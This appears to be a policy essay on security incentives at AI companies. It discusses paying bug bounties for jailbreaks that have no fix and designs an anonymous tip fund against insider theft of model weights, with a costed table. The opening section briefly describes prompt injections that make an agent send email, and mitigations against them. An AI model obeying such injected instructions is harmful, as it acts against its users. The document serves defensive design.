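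*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) argues that a bounty for an AI flaw can be worth paying even if no fix is ready, because accurate documentation is valuable to a system's users and because developers often don't claim that the system is fully robust. By contrast, OpenAI may pay for flaws outside its safety bounty's listed categories only if it can identify discrete steps to repair them.

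The argument is strongest when a warning could change a decision. A developer that cannot block a jailbreak may still be able to watch for it, suspend accounts that use it, delay a release or keep a feature away from risky customers. Google similarly restricted io_uring, a Linux component that speeds up reading and writing data, to trusted parts of its products. Google (2023) reported that 60% of the past year's bounty entries had attacked io_uring, earning about $1 million. The maintainers fixed its flaws promptly, but severe new ones kept appearing, and this pattern justified the restriction better than any single report would have.

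An AI developer could look for similar patterns. If most successful prompt injections made an agent send email, the developer could require the user to approve any email the agent tries to send after reading an untrusted web page. The injections would still work on the model but would do less damage.

There are two good objections to paying for problems without fixes. A collection of working jailbreaks is worth stealing, so the developer has to guard it closely. The developer could also end up paying for endless variants of a problem it already understands. Microsoft dealt with a version of this second problem by narrowing its bounty rules. From October 2017 to March 2018 it excluded several kinds of attack on Control Flow Guard, a mitigation that checks where a program is about to jump. In June it stopped paying for attacks on Control Flow Guard altogether, presumably because it was learning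 little from further examples. A jailbreak bounty could likewise pay in full for the first demonstration of an unfixable weakness, and after that only for reports that reveal a greater danger or suggest a defence.

### A fund for tips at an AI company

The following design is for an AI company with 10,000 employees and contractors. It is meant to catch deliberate theft, sabotage and the sale of access, and leaves carelessness to ordinary security training.

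An outside law firm or non-profit receives the tips. Only the company's independent directors can end its contract, which makes it harder for executives to suppress tips about themselves. The recipient employs two people to read tips and one analyst who can search the company's badge records and access logs. The analyst cannot open model weights or code, because that access would make the analyst another insider worth bribing.

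Employees contact the recipient through an encrypted website, using the anonymous codes described earlier. Suppose an engineer sees a colleague copying a large file to a personal drive at about seven on a Tuesday evening. She reports the time, the desk and what she saw. The recipient asks follow-up questions on the website and checks with her before passing on any detail that only a few people could know. The analyst then looks for the transfer in the logs.

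If the logs show that the colleague had permission, the recipient closes the case and the colleague never hears about it. The engineer receives nothing, because otherwise people could earn money by reporting transfers they knew were approved. If the records match her account and show no approval, she receives $1,000 within two weeks. She receives another $50,000 if an investigation confirms deliberate misconduct, whether or not prosecutors bring charges. The recipient learns her name only when it has to pay her, and never gives it to the company. She can stay anonymous even then by sending the money to a charity.

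A rumour earns no bounty. If someone writes only that a colleague seems disloyal, the recipient seals the tip for a year and reopens it only if another, independent tip names the same person.

The accused also needs protection. The company must not punish anyone on a tip alone. If the logs show a suspicious transfer under way, the company may suspend the person's access for three days, on full pay, while investigators examine the transfer. Before any disciplinary decision, the person sees the evidence, without the tipster's name, and receives independent advice at the fund's expense. The recipient of the tip deletes the allegations a year after clearing the person.

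### What the fund would cost

Suppose the fund receives 120 tips a year. Half are too vague to check. Records support 20 of the other 60, and investigators confirm two of those. Reading and following up a tip takes four hours, and checking its details against records takes ten. Each of the recipient's employees works 1,700 hours a year, and extra staff time costs $100 an hour.

The last column of the table shows a year with ten times as many tips, after a publicised theft has made people nervous. Half of the extra tips are again specific enough to check, but records support only one in twenty of those, and none of the extra tips leads to another thief. The column assumes that the fund hires enough people to keep up with the tips.

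| Cost | 120 tips | 1,200 tips |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient, with two people reading tips | $400,000 | $540,000 |
| Record checks | $170,000 | $600,000 |
| Investigations at $5,000 each | $100,000 (20) | $235,000 (47) |
| Advice for people questioned, at $4,000 each | $20,000 (5) | $48,000 (12) |
| First payments of $1,000 | $20,000 (20) | $47,000 (47) |
| Payments of $50,000 on confirmation | $100,000 (2) | $100,000 (2) |
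| Total | $810,000 | $1,570,000 |

In an ordinary year the fund costs $81 per employee, and only 15% of the money goes to tipsters. If an unauthorised copy of a model's weights causes an average loss of $10 million, as in the earlier example, the fund would pay for itself by stopping one copy every twelve years that the company would otherwise have missed. The $10 million is a guess, but even if the true loss were a tenth as large, stopping one such copy every 15 months would be enough.

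The reward is small for the tipster. The 60 specific tips bring in $120,000 in total, an average of $2,000 each. For an engineer who makes $400,000 a year, that would offset only a 0.5% chance of losing a year's salary. Someone with strong evidence can expect more, but anyone with an ordinary suspicion has to trust the recipient to keep their name secret. If the company found out even one tipster's name, raising the reward would probably not restore that trust.

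### What fails first when tips rise tenfold

A tenfold rise is large, but reports can multiply quickly, as they did at Bugcrowd in March 2026. Most of those reports were false positives or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty the following month because of low-quality reports. The anonymous codes would stop one employee from sending a thousand tips, but the total could still surge if many employees each sent one.

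Even a tenfold increase in tips would only about double the fund's costs, which an AI company could easily afford. Record checks would fall behind first, because one analyst can complete only 170 a year, enough for about 340 tips. The two people reading tips could manage 850. If 1,200 tips arrived, 600 would need checking, and 430 of those would still be waiting at the end of the year. At the analyst's usual pace, the last of them would wait about two and a half years, and any theft would be over by then.

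The company might not notice a growing queue of unchecked tips by looking at its accounts. The fund cannot pay for tips it has not checked, so its spending on rewards would rise much more slowly than the queue. The directors should ask every month how long the oldest unchecked tip has been waiting.

Hiring three more analysts would solve the problem in theory, but finding people who can be trusted with the logs may take longer than the surge lasts. The fund could vet a few former investigators in advance and keep them on call, and it could automate the simplest searches. If software cut the average check from ten hours to two, one analyst could complete all 600 in about 1,200 hours.

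Faster searches reduce innocent employees' privacy, though. If each check concerned a different person, the analyst would look through the records of 6% of the workforce in a year, mostly because of mistaken tips. The software should therefore search only the time and place named in the tip, and an outside auditor should review a sample of the searches.

While the queue is long, the recipient should check tips about ongoing copying or tampering before tips about past events. If a tenth of the specific tips were about ongoing cases, there would be 60 a year, and one analyst could check each within a few days unless they all arrived together. Tipsters would soon learn to call everything urgent, so the recipient would have to set priorities based on the facts in each tip.
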